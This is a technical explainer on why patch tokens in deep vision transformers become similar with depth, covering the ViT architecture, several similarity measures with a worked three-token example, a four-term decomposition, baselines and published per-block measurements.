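# Oversmoothing and patch-token homogenization in deep vision transformers

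## How a vision transformer processes patches, and what it means for them to become alike

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each vector can use information from all the others. A patch's vector at a given layer is called a patch token. In many trained models, the patch tokens of a single image become more similar with depth. Homogenization is a neutral term for this measured rise in similarity, while oversmoothing adds the claim that it has made the tokens less useful.

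People usually notice the problem when they compare the patch tokens of one image in the last layers of a deep model and find them nearly identical. This similarity alone doesn't establish whether the local content of the image is gone or whether anything needs fixing. The reason lies in how the network builds a patch token.

### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design. Its ViT-B/16 model ("Base" size, 16-pixel patches) has 12 blocks and about 86 million parameters. The network cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix then maps each patch to a vector, the patch embedding. In the Base model this vector happens to have 768 entries too, so the mapping does not have to discard any pixel detail.

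Next the network puts a class token at the front of the list. This is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image and corresponds to no patch. Its final state represents the whole image. The network also adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors. Without these embeddings, two patches with the same pixels would have identical tokens at every layer, because nothing in the blocks depends on where a patch sits.

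Stack the 197 vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z_0$. Block number $\ell$, for $\ell = 1, \dots, 12$, turns $Z_{\ell-1}$ into $Z_\ell$ in two steps:

$$Z'_\ell = Z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(Z_{\ell-1}))$$

$$Z_\ell = Z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Z'_\ell))$$

LN is LayerNorm. It takes one token at a time, shifts and rescales its 768 entries to mean zero and variance one, and then applies a learned scale and offset. MLP is a small two-layer network that widens each token to 3,072 entries, applies a nonlinear function (GELU) and narrows it back to 768. It uses the same weights for every token and never looks at two tokens together. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only part of the block that moves information between positions. Write $Y$ for its normalized input. Then

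$$\mathrm{MSA}(Y) = \sum_{h=1}^{12} A_h\, Y\, W_V^h W_O^h, \qquad A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Y W_Q^h (Y W_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

The index $h$ runs over 12 heads, which work in parallel. The learned matrices $W_Q^h$, $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$ map each token to a query, a key and a value of 64 entries each, and $W_O^h$ maps the head's output back to 768 entries. The softmax turns each row of query–key scores into non-negative weights that sum to one. The attention matrix $A_h$ is therefore a 197 by 197 table of averaging weights, where row $i$ gives the weight of each token's value in the update for token $i$.

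The terms $Z_{\ell-1}$ and $Z'_\ell$ on the right-hand sides are the residual connections. Because of them, each step adds to a token instead of replacing it. A patch token that leaves block 12 is its starting vector plus 24 updates, 12 from attention and 12 from the MLPs. This is a reason to expect some local content to survive, but the updates can be much larger than the starting vector or cancel parts of it.

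Patch tokens start to mix information in the early layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image. Attention is meant to bring information from other patches into each token, so a deep patch token that held only its own patch would be a sign that attention had failed to do this.

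In the original vision transformer, the classifier uses only the class token from the last block. The patch tokens that leave that block have no effect on the loss, so training does not directly optimize them to hold any information. The patch tokens one block earlier do affect the loss, because the class token attends to them in the last block. In models with a patch-level loss, or with a classifier that averages the patch tokens, the final patch tokens also affect the loss.

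### The mean component and the deviation component

Now set the class token aside and let $X$ be the matrix of patch tokens at some layer, with $n = 196$ rows. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of $n$ ones and $I$ the identity matrix. Then

$$X = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top X \;+\; \left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right) X.$$

The first term, the mean component, is the average of the image's patch tokens, copied to every row. The second, the deviation component, is what remains of each token after subtracting that average. (LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, but it averages over the entries of a single token.) The deviation component contains all the differences between patch tokens, so it is zero if they are all equal.

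Much of the literature names the two parts with terms from signal processing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) call them the "direct-current" and "high-frequency" components in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, while Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) use "low-frequency" and "high-frequency" in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*. Both pairs of terms come from a Fourier transform across the sequence of tokens, in which only the constant term counts as low. The name "high-frequency" is therefore misleading, because it covers slow changes from the left side of the image to the right as well as fine textures.

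Because the deviations sum to zero, the total squared length of the tokens is the squared length of the mean component plus that of the deviation component. Suppose the average token has length 10 and every patch token differs from it by a vector of length 1. The deviation component then accounts for 1/101 of the total squared length, and no two tokens point more than about 11.5 degrees apart. The tokens look nearly identical, but anyone with the whole set can recover all their differences by subtracting the average.

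Nearly all the theory of oversmoothing is about whether the deviation component shrinks relative to the mean component with depth, and several remedies work by enlarging the deviation component again.

### Three claims that travel together

Discussions of oversmoothing tend to bundle three separate statements:

1. The patch tokens of an image become more similar with depth.
2. The tokens lose information about their own patches.
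3. The model performs worse.

A similarity score can show that patch tokens have become alike, but the claims that this reduces expressive power and limits useful depth need separate evidence, which is often missing. Wang and colleagues prove that repeated multiplication by softmax attention matrices leaves only the mean component in the limit. They describe this as a loss of expressive power and offer it as the explanation for why deeper vision transformers stop improving. To support that explanation, they cite an earlier result in which a plain 32-layer model did worse than a 24-layer one, which is compatible with smoothing but also with ordinary difficulties in training deep networks. Recent papers still make these claims together. *Wavy Transformer* (2025) says deep transformers often suffer from tokens that all become identical, and treats this as an obstacle to greater depth. *Frequency-Aware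 Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) links stacked attention to reduced token diversity and then to poorer features in a single sentence.

The term "oversmoothing" comes from work on graph neural networks, where each node of a graph repeatedly updates its vector using those of its neighbours. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that the standard graph convolution is a form of smoothing, and that smoothing helps at first. On a citation network with 20 labelled papers per class, adding neighbour averaging to a two-layer network raised accuracy from about 56% to about 80%. But repeating the averaging too many times makes nodes from different classes indistinguishable, which hurts classification. Attention can be treated as a similar process, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as edges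 that the network recomputes for each input. Lee (2025) develops this parallel at length in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*.

Graph researchers have since begun to separate the three claims. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, give a simple counterexample. If all the nodes of one class collapse to one point and all the nodes of another class collapse to a different point, a similarity measure will register a collapse, but classification stays easy because accuracy depends on whether the classes remain separable. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, studied the cause by analysing the components of 128-layer graph networks. Neighbour averaging on its own raised similarity only slowly. The linear maps and activation functions caused most of the collapse by driving every vector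 toward zero, a long-known source of vanishing gradients. With residual connections and batch normalization, the researchers trained graph networks of up to 1,024 layers. Vision transformers already have residual connections and normalization, so this diagnosis does not carry over to them, but a similarity measure can still register a collapse that averaging did not cause.

If the patch tokens of an image are exactly equal, no decoder can tell from them which patch was which. No later block can make them differ again, because equal tokens form equal queries, receive equal averages and pass through the same MLP. But tokens become exactly equal only in the limit of infinite depth, and trained networks have a finite number of layers. Nearly equal tokens can still hold all the information that distinguishes the patches, as the example with lengths 10 and 1 shows.

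A vision transformer can classify images more accurately even when its tokens are more similar. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, changed some attention heads to output the difference between a token's value and the attention-weighted average, where an ordinary head outputs the average. Token similarity was low at every layer of their baseline ViT-B and steadily higher in the modified models, especially in the deeper layers. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.45% for the baseline to 82.73% with three modified heads per layer. The variance within each image shrank as a share of the total while the variance between classes grew, which generally makes classes easier to tell apart. The smoothing may not have caused the gain, because the new heads also change what a layer can compute.

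Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, come closest to testing all three claims on the same models. They trained four sizes of vision transformer with DINO, a method that trains class tokens to agree across different crops of an image. They then repeated the training with iBOT added, a patch-token loss that trains the network to predict, for masked patches, the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. At all four sizes, adding iBOT lowered the effective rank of the patch tokens, a continuous count of the directions in use, and improved classification, segmentation and detection. In the two smaller models, a linear map could recover local colour and texture about equally well with and without iBOT. In the two larger ones, it recovered less from the last block with iBOT, on all six descriptors tested. Plain DINO more often did better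 on copy detection, which depends more on fine visual identity.

### Reading a deep patch token as a description of its region

Similarity between patch tokens matters to anyone who uses the token at row 7, column 3 of the grid to describe what the image shows at that position. It may not matter much to someone who only wants a label for the whole image.

Many methods use individual patch tokens. A linear segmentation model assigns a class to each patch from its token. Label propagation in video, which Weng and colleagues use as one of their tests, carries an object's mask from frame to frame by matching patch tokens. Researchers who want to see what a model has learned often choose one patch, colour the rest of the image by similarity to it, and read the result as a map of what belongs together. If the mean component dominates, such a map can look almost uniform even where the deviation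 component still separates a window from the wall around it.

A multimodal language model takes patch tokens from a vision encoder as part of its input, and the same assumption can fail during its training. *DV-SFT* (2026) supervises these visual tokens directly, alongside the usual training on text. Without an added smoothing step, this improved very little on ordinary fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that, after the encoder, each token carries context from the entire image as well as the content of its own patch.

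A patch token can take on image-wide content while either keeping or losing its own, and the similarity score may look much the same in both cases. That is presumably why *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) pairs a similarity measure with an occlusion test, which hides all but one or two patches and records how far accuracy drops. Someone who wrongly concludes that similar tokens have lost their patch-specific content may retrain a model when subtracting the shared content would have been enough. The opposite mistake may lead to weeks spent fitting a decoder to tokens that no longer contain the detail.

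The first step is to measure the similarity between patch tokens at each layer, both with the mean component included and with it removed. The next is to find what in the network causes it, because averaging by attention and a training loss that rewards agreement between patches can give the same score but call for different treatment. Further tests can then show whether the tokens still contain local content, and in what form. A remedy is warranted only if those tests, or a task that needs an output at every image location, show that the model has lost local detail that matters. The remedy then needs checking on the same tests and tasks, because it can make the tokens less similar without restoring any of the missing detail.

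## Measuring how alike patch tokens are

A similarity measurement reduces the patch tokens of one image, at one point in the network, to a single number. Two measurements of the same model can differ because they use different tokens or because only one removes the mean component. It is best to choose the tokens first, then compute several measures and compare them with baselines. The baselines matter because the patches of a photograph resemble one another even before the network processes them.

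### Choosing the tokens

The natural places to measure similarity are the input to the first block and the output of every block, which together give a curve over depth. If something downstream uses the tokens at another point, such as after a final LayerNorm, similarity needs to be measured there too. The choice of point can change the result a good deal. In the ViT-B that Dovonon and colleagues measured, LayerNorm raised the effective rank of the tokens (defined below) by about 10, while attention and the MLP each lowered it by about 10. In DeiT3-L, a large supervised vision transformer, LayerNorm lowered the mean cosine similarity by 0.17 and attention raised it by 0.21. If one model is measured after a LayerNorm and another after an MLP, the difference between them may mostly reflect where the measurements were taken.

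LayerNorm can change the measured similarity between patch tokens because its learned scale shrinks or enlarges individual channels (entries of the token vector) and its learned offset adds the same vector to every token of every image.

The calculation should exclude the class token, as in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* (2021). With 196 patches, about 1% of token pairs include the class token, so it barely changes an average over pairs, but it can add its own direction to a rank measure. Its similarity to the patches also changes differently within a block than the similarity among patches does. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, averaged cosine similarities over 1,000 images in DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO. The LayerNorm before attention brought the similarity between the class token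 and patches close to zero, and attention then raised it sharply. Similarity among the patches fell only slightly through that LayerNorm and stayed positive.

High-norm tokens, which are unusually long and carry image-wide rather than local content, need more care. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) flags every patch token whose length exceeds a fixed threshold. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) set the threshold separately for each model, at the 98th percentile of token lengths over 5,000 images. They measured the lengths before the final LayerNorm, because normalization brings tokens to similar lengths, which hides the outliers. This cutoff flags 2% of the tokens in any model, including the original DINO, where they saw no outliers, so the lengths are worth plotting first to see whether a separate group of long tokens exists. An attention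 map is a poor substitute for this plot because, in the large version of DINOv2, some patches received very high attention from the class token without having high norms. If the plot shows a separate group, every measure should appear both with and without those tokens.

The studies here use between 1,000 and 5,000 images. The score should be computed for each image separately, and the average and spread taken afterwards, because pooling tokens from many images into one matrix measures something different. The number of tokens per image should also stay fixed, since it limits the maximum value of a rank measure. The arithmetic needs 32-bit precision because bfloat16, the 16-bit format many models run in, rounds any cosine above about 0.998 to 1.

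### Five measures on three tokens

Take an "image" with three patches, whose tokens have three channels:

$$x_1 = (10, 1, 0), \qquad x_2 = (10, 0, 1), \qquad x_3 = (10, -1, -1).$$

Their average is $\bar{x} = (10, 0, 0)$, and the deviations $d_i = x_i - \bar{x}$ are $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,-1,-1)$. The tokens share a large offset and differ only slightly, as patch tokens in a deep layer often do.

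**Raw cosine similarity** is the average cosine of the angle between two different tokens:

$$c_{\text{raw}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}.$$

Wang et al. and Dovonon et al. both use this average, which excludes pairs of a token with itself. The three pairs in the example have similarities of 0.990, 0.975 and 0.975, so the mean is 0.980.

If there are many tokens and they all have about the same length, the mean raw cosine is close to the mean component's share of the total squared length. A published mean cosine of 0.7 therefore implies that differences between tokens account for about 30% of the squared length, so the tokens are not near-duplicates.

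The weakness of raw cosine is that any component the tokens share raises it, even if their differences stay the same. Doubling the shared offset, so that the tokens become $(20,1,0)$, $(20,0,1)$ and $(20,-1,-1)$, raises the mean to 0.995 without changing the differences between the tokens.

A single large channel can be enough to make patch tokens look alike by cosine similarity. Suppose 767 of a token's 768 channels hold independent random values with mean zero and variance one, and the remaining channel equals 50 in every token. The cosine between two such tokens is about 2500/3267, or 0.77, and it falls to about zero if that one channel is dropped. Real models do have channels with very large values. Marouani and colleagues found some in a DINOv2 model that had large values in patch tokens and almost none in the class token. A useful check is to recompute the cosine without the few channels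 that have the largest average magnitude.

Some work, including *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, uses the absolute value of each cosine instead. The two versions give the same result on the example, but the absolute version counts tokens that point in opposite directions as identical.

**Centred cosine similarity** applies the same formula to the deviations:

$$c_{\text{cen}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{d_i^\top d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

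In the example, the three pairs of centered tokens have cosine similarities of 0, −0.707 and −0.707, with a mean of −0.471. Doubling the offset doesn't change these values, because centering removes it before the similarities are calculated.

A mean centred cosine near zero is not evidence that a model's tokens are diverse. The deviations always sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their mean cosine must be exactly $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the image contains. This is −0.5 for three tokens (the example gives −0.471 because the third deviation is longer than the others) and −0.005 for 196 tokens. The separate values are more informative and can be shown, for example, as a map of the centred similarity between one patch and all the others, or as a plot of centred similarity against distance on the grid. The mean of the absolute values also works as a summary. It would be about 0.03 for random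 directions in 768 dimensions, and higher values mean that the deviations line up along fewer directions.

Centred cosine does not measure the size of the deviations, so it would stay the same if every deviation shrank to a thousandth of its length. High-norm tokens also distort it. Suppose that the ordinary tokens have deviations of length 1 in unrelated directions, and that 4 of the 196 tokens carry an extra vector of length 100, the same in all four. These four pull the average about 2 units in their direction. Measured from the new average, every ordinary token has an added deviation of about 2 units in the opposite direction, so the centred cosine between ordinary tokens rises from about 0 to about 0.8. Avoiding this requires removing the high-norm tokens before computing the average.

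**The deviation-to-mean ratio** compares the sizes of the two components. With $D$ for the deviation component and $M$ for the mean component,

$$r = \frac{\|D\|_F}{\|M\|_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The example gives $2/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.115, and doubling the offset halves this to 0.058. Dovonon and colleagues write the ratio with the symbol $\|\cdot\|_2$, which for a matrix usually means the spectral norm, the largest singular value. That version gives 0.100 on the same tokens, so a reported ratio should say which norm it uses.

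*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) measures token similarity with the numerator alone, $\|D\|_F$. In the example it equals 2 for both offsets, which is appropriate if only the differences between tokens matter. But halving every token also halves the numerator, even though the tokens are no more alike than before. In a network whose token norms grow with depth, the numerator can rise while the ratio falls.

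Neither version shows whether deviations of a given total size spread over a hundred directions or all lie along one line.

**Effective rank** counts directions. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of a token matrix measure how far the tokens extend along a set of perpendicular directions, and the exact rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. That number is of little use for a trained network, because rounding error and tiny fluctuations keep nearly all of them above zero. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, replaces it with a continuous count:

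$$\text{erank}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank equals 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and $k$ if $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The raw tokens in the example have singular values 17.3, 1.73 and 1, for an effective rank of 1.63. Centring removes the largest and leaves 1.73 and 1, for an effective rank of 1.93. The exact rank falls from 3 to 2, but the effective rank rises because no single direction dominates any more. Doubling the offset lowers the raw effective rank to 1.36 and doesn't change the centred one.

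The formula uses the singular values rather than their squares, which correspond to variance, so weak directions get more weight. With squares, the raw tokens would score 1.08 instead of 1.63. The extra weight helps detect detail in low-variance directions, but noise spread thinly over many directions can also make the effective rank misleadingly high.

**The number of components that explain 90% of variance** comes from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the centred tokens vary most. If $\lambda_j$ is the share of variance along direction $j$, in descending order, then

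$$k_{90} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j \ge 0.9\Big\}.$$

In the example, the shares are 75% and 25%, so the count is 2. Without centring, the offset alone accounts for 98.7% of the squared length, so the count is 1.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LRCP*, applied this count to the visual tokens at each layer of three multimodal language models. One model produces a variable number of tokens per image, so they fixed it at 1,024 to keep the counts comparable. They also dropped 80% of the tokens at random and found that the dominant directions hardly changed. This test is useful on any model for checking whether the dominant directions belong to the tokens in general or depend on a handful of them.

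The count is easy to explain, but it ignores the last 10% of the variance, which may well contain fine local detail.

| Measure | Offset 10 | Offset 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean raw cosine | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| Mean centred cosine | −0.471 | −0.471 |
| Deviation-to-mean ratio (Frobenius) | 0.115 | 0.058 |
| Effective rank, raw | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| Effective rank, centred | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Components for 90% of variance, centred | 2 | 2 |

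### When the measures disagree

Theoretical papers use three of these measures to define what it means for tokens to converge as the number of layers goes to infinity. Dovonon and colleagues put the definitions in order:

- *Input convergence*: the deviation-to-mean ratio goes to 0, so all tokens approach the same vector.
- *Angle convergence*: the mean raw cosine goes to 1, so all tokens approach the same direction.
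- *Rank collapse*: the effective rank goes to 1, so all tokens approach the same line through the origin.

Input convergence implies angle convergence, which implies rank collapse, but neither converse holds. The tokens $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ point the same way but are different vectors. A vector $v$ and its negative $-v$ form a rank-one matrix, but the cosine between them is −1. If half of an image's 196 tokens equal $v$ and the other half equal $-v$, the mean raw cosine is about −0.005, close to that of random vectors, even though all the tokens lie on one line. The effective rank and the mean absolute cosine are both exactly 1 in this case, so either one detects the collapse.

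A proof of rank collapse therefore doesn't establish that tokens become identical. If every token is either $v$ or $-v$, its sign still distinguishes two groups of patches, which might be object and background.

The ordering applies to limits, and at any finite depth the measures can move in different directions. Wu and colleagues followed 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through four pretrained language models. The absolute cosine between tokens rose with depth, but the token matrices kept full rank, with smallest singular values well above zero. The three-token example also combines a high cosine (0.98) with full rank (3). In the ViT-L that Dovonon and colleagues measured, the MLP layers raised the deviation-to-mean ratio by 0.62 and lowered the effective rank by 17. Both can happen if the differences between tokens grow but concentrate in fewer directions.

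The deviation-to-mean ratio and the centred effective rank work well together for a first diagnosis. The ratio measures how large the differences between tokens are relative to their mean, and the effective rank measures how many directions those differences occupy. Raw cosine similarity is also worth reporting, mainly because most of the literature uses it.

### What the shared part is made of

All these measures look at one image at a time, so they can't tell whether the offset of 10 in the example is a description of this image or a constant that the model adds to everything. To separate the two, take many images and write the token of image $i$ at position $p$ as a sum of four terms:

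$$x_{i,p} = m + a_p + b_i + e_{i,p}.$$

- $m$, the constant of the model, is the average over all images and positions.
- $a_p$, the position term, is the average at position $p$ over all images, minus $m$.
- $b_i$, the image term, is the average over all patches of image $i$, minus $m$.
- $e_{i,p}$, the patch-specific remainder, is whatever is left.

If every image supplies one token for every position, the cross terms average to zero and the mean squared length splits exactly:

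$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \|m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|b\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e\|^2.$$

Only the last three terms are variance in the statistical sense, but the list includes the constant because raw cosine similarity depends on it. Removing high-norm tokens leaves holes in the grid, so the shares no longer add up exactly. The mean component of image $i$ is $m + b_i$, and the deviation component is $a_p + e_{i,p}$.

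The table below adds a second image to the three-token example to show how much a within-image score leaves undetermined. In every row, both images have a raw cosine of 0.98, a deviation-to-mean ratio of 0.115 and an effective rank of 1.63.

| Tokens of the second image | Constant | Position | Image | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, −1), (10, 1, 1) | 98.7% | 0 | 0 | 1.3% |
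| (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1), (10, −1, −1) | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0 | 0 |
| (−10, −1, 0), (−10, 0, −1), (−10, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| (−10, 1, 0), (−10, 0, 1), (−10, −1, −1) | 0 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0 |

A large constant is the most harmless reason for a high cosine, because it carries no information about any image and subtracting one fixed vector removes it. A large image term means that all the patches of an image share a summary of it, which may be just what a classifier needs but doesn't describe any single patch. The position term makes tokens differ from one another but carries no information about what the image shows. In the second and fourth rows, the tokens are as distinct as in the other two, but their differences would be the same for a photograph of a dog as for a photograph of a wall.

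The remainder is the share most directly related to local content, but its size doesn't measure how much local detail it holds. A small remainder can hold a lot of detail, and a large one can hold noise or context from other patches, so it still needs a decoding test.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies a three-term version of this split to a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model of the same size, using 5,000 ImageNet images. It adapts the approach of *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023), which separates position from context in language models. The terms are the constant, the position term and a "content residual", which equals $b_i + e_{i,p}$ in the notation above. This grouping is too coarse to diagnose homogenization. If every patch token turned into the same summary of its image, the content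 residual would stay large while the patch-specific remainder $e_{i,p}$ fell to zero. The paper names a further split by image as a possible extension. Averaging the content residual over the patches of each image gives the image term $b_i$, and subtracting it leaves $e_{i,p}$.

The paper checks the split with a position probe, a linear classifier that predicts a token's grid location from that token alone. On the full tokens, the probe is nearly perfect in the early layers of both models. Its accuracy stays higher for DINOv2 through layers 5 to 8 and ends near 20% for both models, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. The probe was apparently scored on the same tokens it was trained on, so these accuracies may be slightly high. On the content residual, accuracy falls to chance at every layer.

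The probe's chance-level accuracy is only weak evidence that position no longer affects the residual. If the probe ran on the same images used to compute the position averages, subtracting those averages gave every position a mean of zero. A linear classifier of this kind, trained on equally many tokens per position, can then do no better than ignore its input. In that case, the result confirms only that the subtraction worked. Position could still affect the residual in other ways. For example, tokens at the border might vary less than tokens in the centre, which a nonlinear probe might detect.

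The size of the position term is also a poor guide to its shape. In the supervised model, the position averages start out arranged like the two-dimensional grid and condense nearly onto a line by layer 5, while in DINOv2 they keep the grid arrangement throughout. A position term can also hide changes between layers. DINOv2's early and late layers look fairly similar when the full tokens are compared, but much less similar once the position term is removed.

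The second half of the method, which gives it its name, is meant to identify which terms drive attention. It breaks each head's query–key matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and computes how strongly each term acts along each pair. Interactions that involve content account for most of the total in both models, and pairs that combine content with position account for more of it in DINOv2 than in the supervised model. However, the calculation uses scores from before the softmax. Any part shared by all of an image's keys, including the image term, adds the same amount to every score in a row, so the softmax cancels it. Some of the total attributed to content may therefore not affect where attention goes.

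### Baselines

A mean cosine of 0.6 in the last block could be a sharp rise or no change, depending on how similar the tokens were at the start, so the obvious comparison is with the input patches. Patches from a photograph of a clear sky, for example, are similar before the network processes them. Baxevanakis and colleagues computed the cosine between each patch and its four immediate neighbours right after the patch embedding. Repeating this calculation at every later layer shows how much similarity the network has added. They found that high-norm tokens in the largest DINOv2 model were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to be in low-information areas. Dropping the high-norm tokens therefore also drops some of the most repetitive patches, so the input baseline should leave out the same positions.

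Pairs of tokens from different images provide another comparison, and they tie in with the four-term split. Leaving aside small corrections, the average inner product between two tokens depends only on what the pair has in common:

| Pair | What the average inner product contains |
|---|---|
| Same image, different positions | constant + image term |
| Different images, same position | constant + position term |
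| Different images, different positions | constant |

If patches from unrelated images are nearly as similar as patches from the same image, most of the similarity score comes from a component that is constant across images. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, drew token pairs at random from across the ImageNet validation set, so almost all the pairs came from different images. Their vision transformer had a low average cosine similarity at every layer. Tokens within each image could still be nearly identical, so this result isn't evidence against homogenization.

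Tokens in language models tend to crowd into a narrow range of directions. Godey and colleagues report an earlier finding, by Biś and colleagues, that most of this crowding comes from a drift all tokens share, and that subtracting the average token left the directions almost evenly spread. This finding is only an analogy for patch tokens. The average is taken over a whole collection of text, so it corresponds to the constant $m$, and subtracting $m$ from patch tokens would leave the image term in place. The evidence that drift explains the crowding in vision models is also unsettled. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, concluded that drift could account for the crowding in some convolutional networks but not in vision transformers. The 2024 version reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

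The remaining baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture, run on the same images, with random weights drawn from the model's own initialization scheme. It shows how much similarity the architecture produces before training. If its tokens are already as alike as the trained network's, the training loss is an unlikely cause. Godey and colleagues added a shared vector to random inputs and passed them through a single untrained block of the kind used in BERT, a language model. The outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs, whatever the size of the shared vector. Wu and colleagues compared random and pretrained versions of several BERT variants. With attention alone, the deviation component shrank toward zero in both, but adding LayerNorm to the random version was enough to keep it stable. Results from language models may not carry over to a given vision transformer, but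 the test takes little compute because it needs no training and a few random seeds are enough to show the spread.

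## Which trained models show rising similarity with depth

In most vision transformers trained on ImageNet, patch tokens become more alike over the last few blocks. Published values for the final mean cosine similarity between tokens range from about 0.5 to a little over 0.7. The size of the rise depends on the training objective and on where the comparison starts, and in at least one small model the tokens become less alike.

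### Two observations from 2021

Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepViT*, trained vision transformers of different depths on ImageNet and found that accuracy stopped improving after 24 blocks. To find out why, they compared attention across blocks. For each head and token, they computed the cosine similarity between the attention weights that all tokens give to that token in one block and in another. In a 32-block model, more than 90% of the comparisons after the 17th block counted as similar, which they named attention collapse. From about the 20th block onward, each block's output was also close to the final output.

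These are similarities between layers, whereas homogenization is similarity between the patches of one image. If the last ten blocks of a network left their input unchanged, each token would stay the same from block to block but differ from its neighbours as much as before. Later papers still cite DeepViT as evidence that patch tokens become identical. The attention maps give some indirect support for that reading, because they were nearly uniform in the deep blocks, so attention added almost the same vector to every token.

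*Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* measured the mean absolute cosine similarity between patch tokens over 10,000 ImageNet training images. In the main model, a 24-block DeiT-Base (DeiT is a recipe for training vision transformers on ImageNet alone), similarity rose with depth and was above 0.7 after the last block. Similarity also rose in Swin-Base, a transformer that merges neighbouring patches in stages. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, showed no clear rise when each location in its feature map counted as a patch.

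Attention may explain that contrast, but ResNet-50 also differs from DeiT in many other ways. The curves are also hard to compare directly because Swin and ResNet-50 have fewer positions in their later stages, each covering a larger area, while DeiT keeps the same grid throughout.

### Readings block by block

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports raw and centred cosine similarity for every block of three pretrained models, averaged over the ImageNet validation set. The table shows a selection of these values, with blocks numbered from 1.

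| Measured after | ViT-S raw | ViT-S centred | ViT-B raw | ViT-B centred | ViT-L raw | ViT-L centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 0.325 | 0.020 | 0.540 | 0.021 | 0.295 | 0.021 |
| Position embedding | 0.191 | −0.002 | 0.210 | −0.005 | 0.059 | −0.005 |
| Block 1 | 0.437 | 0.001 | 0.489 | 0.000 | 0.090 | −0.004 |
| Block 3 | 0.227 | −0.004 | 0.209 | −0.004 | 0.108 | −0.004 |
| Block 7 | 0.242 | 0.084 | 0.238 | 0.014 | 0.209 | −0.004 |
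| Block 9 | 0.247 | 0.048 | 0.254 | 0.011 | 0.202 | −0.004 |
| Block 12 | 0.517 | 0.012 | 0.686 | 0.005 | 0.202 | 0.005 |
| Block 18 | – | – | – | – | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Block 24 | – | – | – | – | 0.481 | 0.111 |

Raw cosine follows roughly the same pattern in all three models. It drops when the network adds position embeddings, spikes at block 1 in the two smaller models, stays fairly low through the middle blocks, and rises towards the end.

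The size of the increase depends on the starting layer. In ViT-B, raw cosine similarity nearly triples between block 7 and block 12, but it rises only from 0.540 at the patch embeddings to 0.686 at block 12. The dip in between comes at least partly from the position embeddings, which have about 1.2 times the norm of the patch embeddings in this model, so it doesn't show that the tokens have gained local content.

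ViT-L has twice as many blocks as ViT-B but ends with a lower cosine similarity, 0.481. More blocks therefore don't always mean more similar tokens, although the two models also differ in width.

Krishna Kumar describes a three-phase "Cliff-Plateau-Climb" pattern in centred cosine, with a sharp early fall, a long stretch near zero and a late rise. In the published numbers, only ViT-L has a late rise. In ViT-S, centred cosine peaks at block 7 and then falls, and in ViT-B it stays below 0.015 from the position embedding onward. The pattern fits raw cosine better.

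The late rise to 0.111 in ViT-L shows that some tokens have moved much farther from the average than others, as high-norm tokens would. If every token's deviation from the average had the same length, the similarity would be −0.005 for any image. The rise is therefore not evidence that tokens in general have become alike.

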